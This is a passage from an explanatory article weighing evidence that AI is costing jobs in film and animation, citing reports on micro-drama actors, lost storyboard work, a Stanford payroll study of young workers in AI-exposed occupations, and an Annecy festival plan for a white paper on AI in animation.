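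More specific evidence points to lost work, but it is thin. Tangermann writes that AI is already putting performers out of work, and links to a June 2026 Business Insider report on actors in micro-dramas, very short serials watched on phones. Hulsing's lost storyboard work is one person's experience. Outside film, three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, studied American payroll records in 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Most of those young people were in fields such as software and customer service, but del Toro fears the same pattern in film.

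The evidence therefore favours the pessimists for now, at least about storyboards, lighting and minor acting work. Some people can already name jobs they have lost, while the extra films that are supposed to make up for those losses are mostly still plans. That could change if Acme makes its ten films with full crews, or if many more directors like Zholdaskali begin to work regularly.

Hundreds of animators go to Annecy each year for job interviews. When Screen Daily (2026) asked Jean what AI would do to their careers, he said that he could not predict it and that the studios should answer. The festival held a day of discussion to start work on a white paper on AI in animation, which it plans to publish in 2029.
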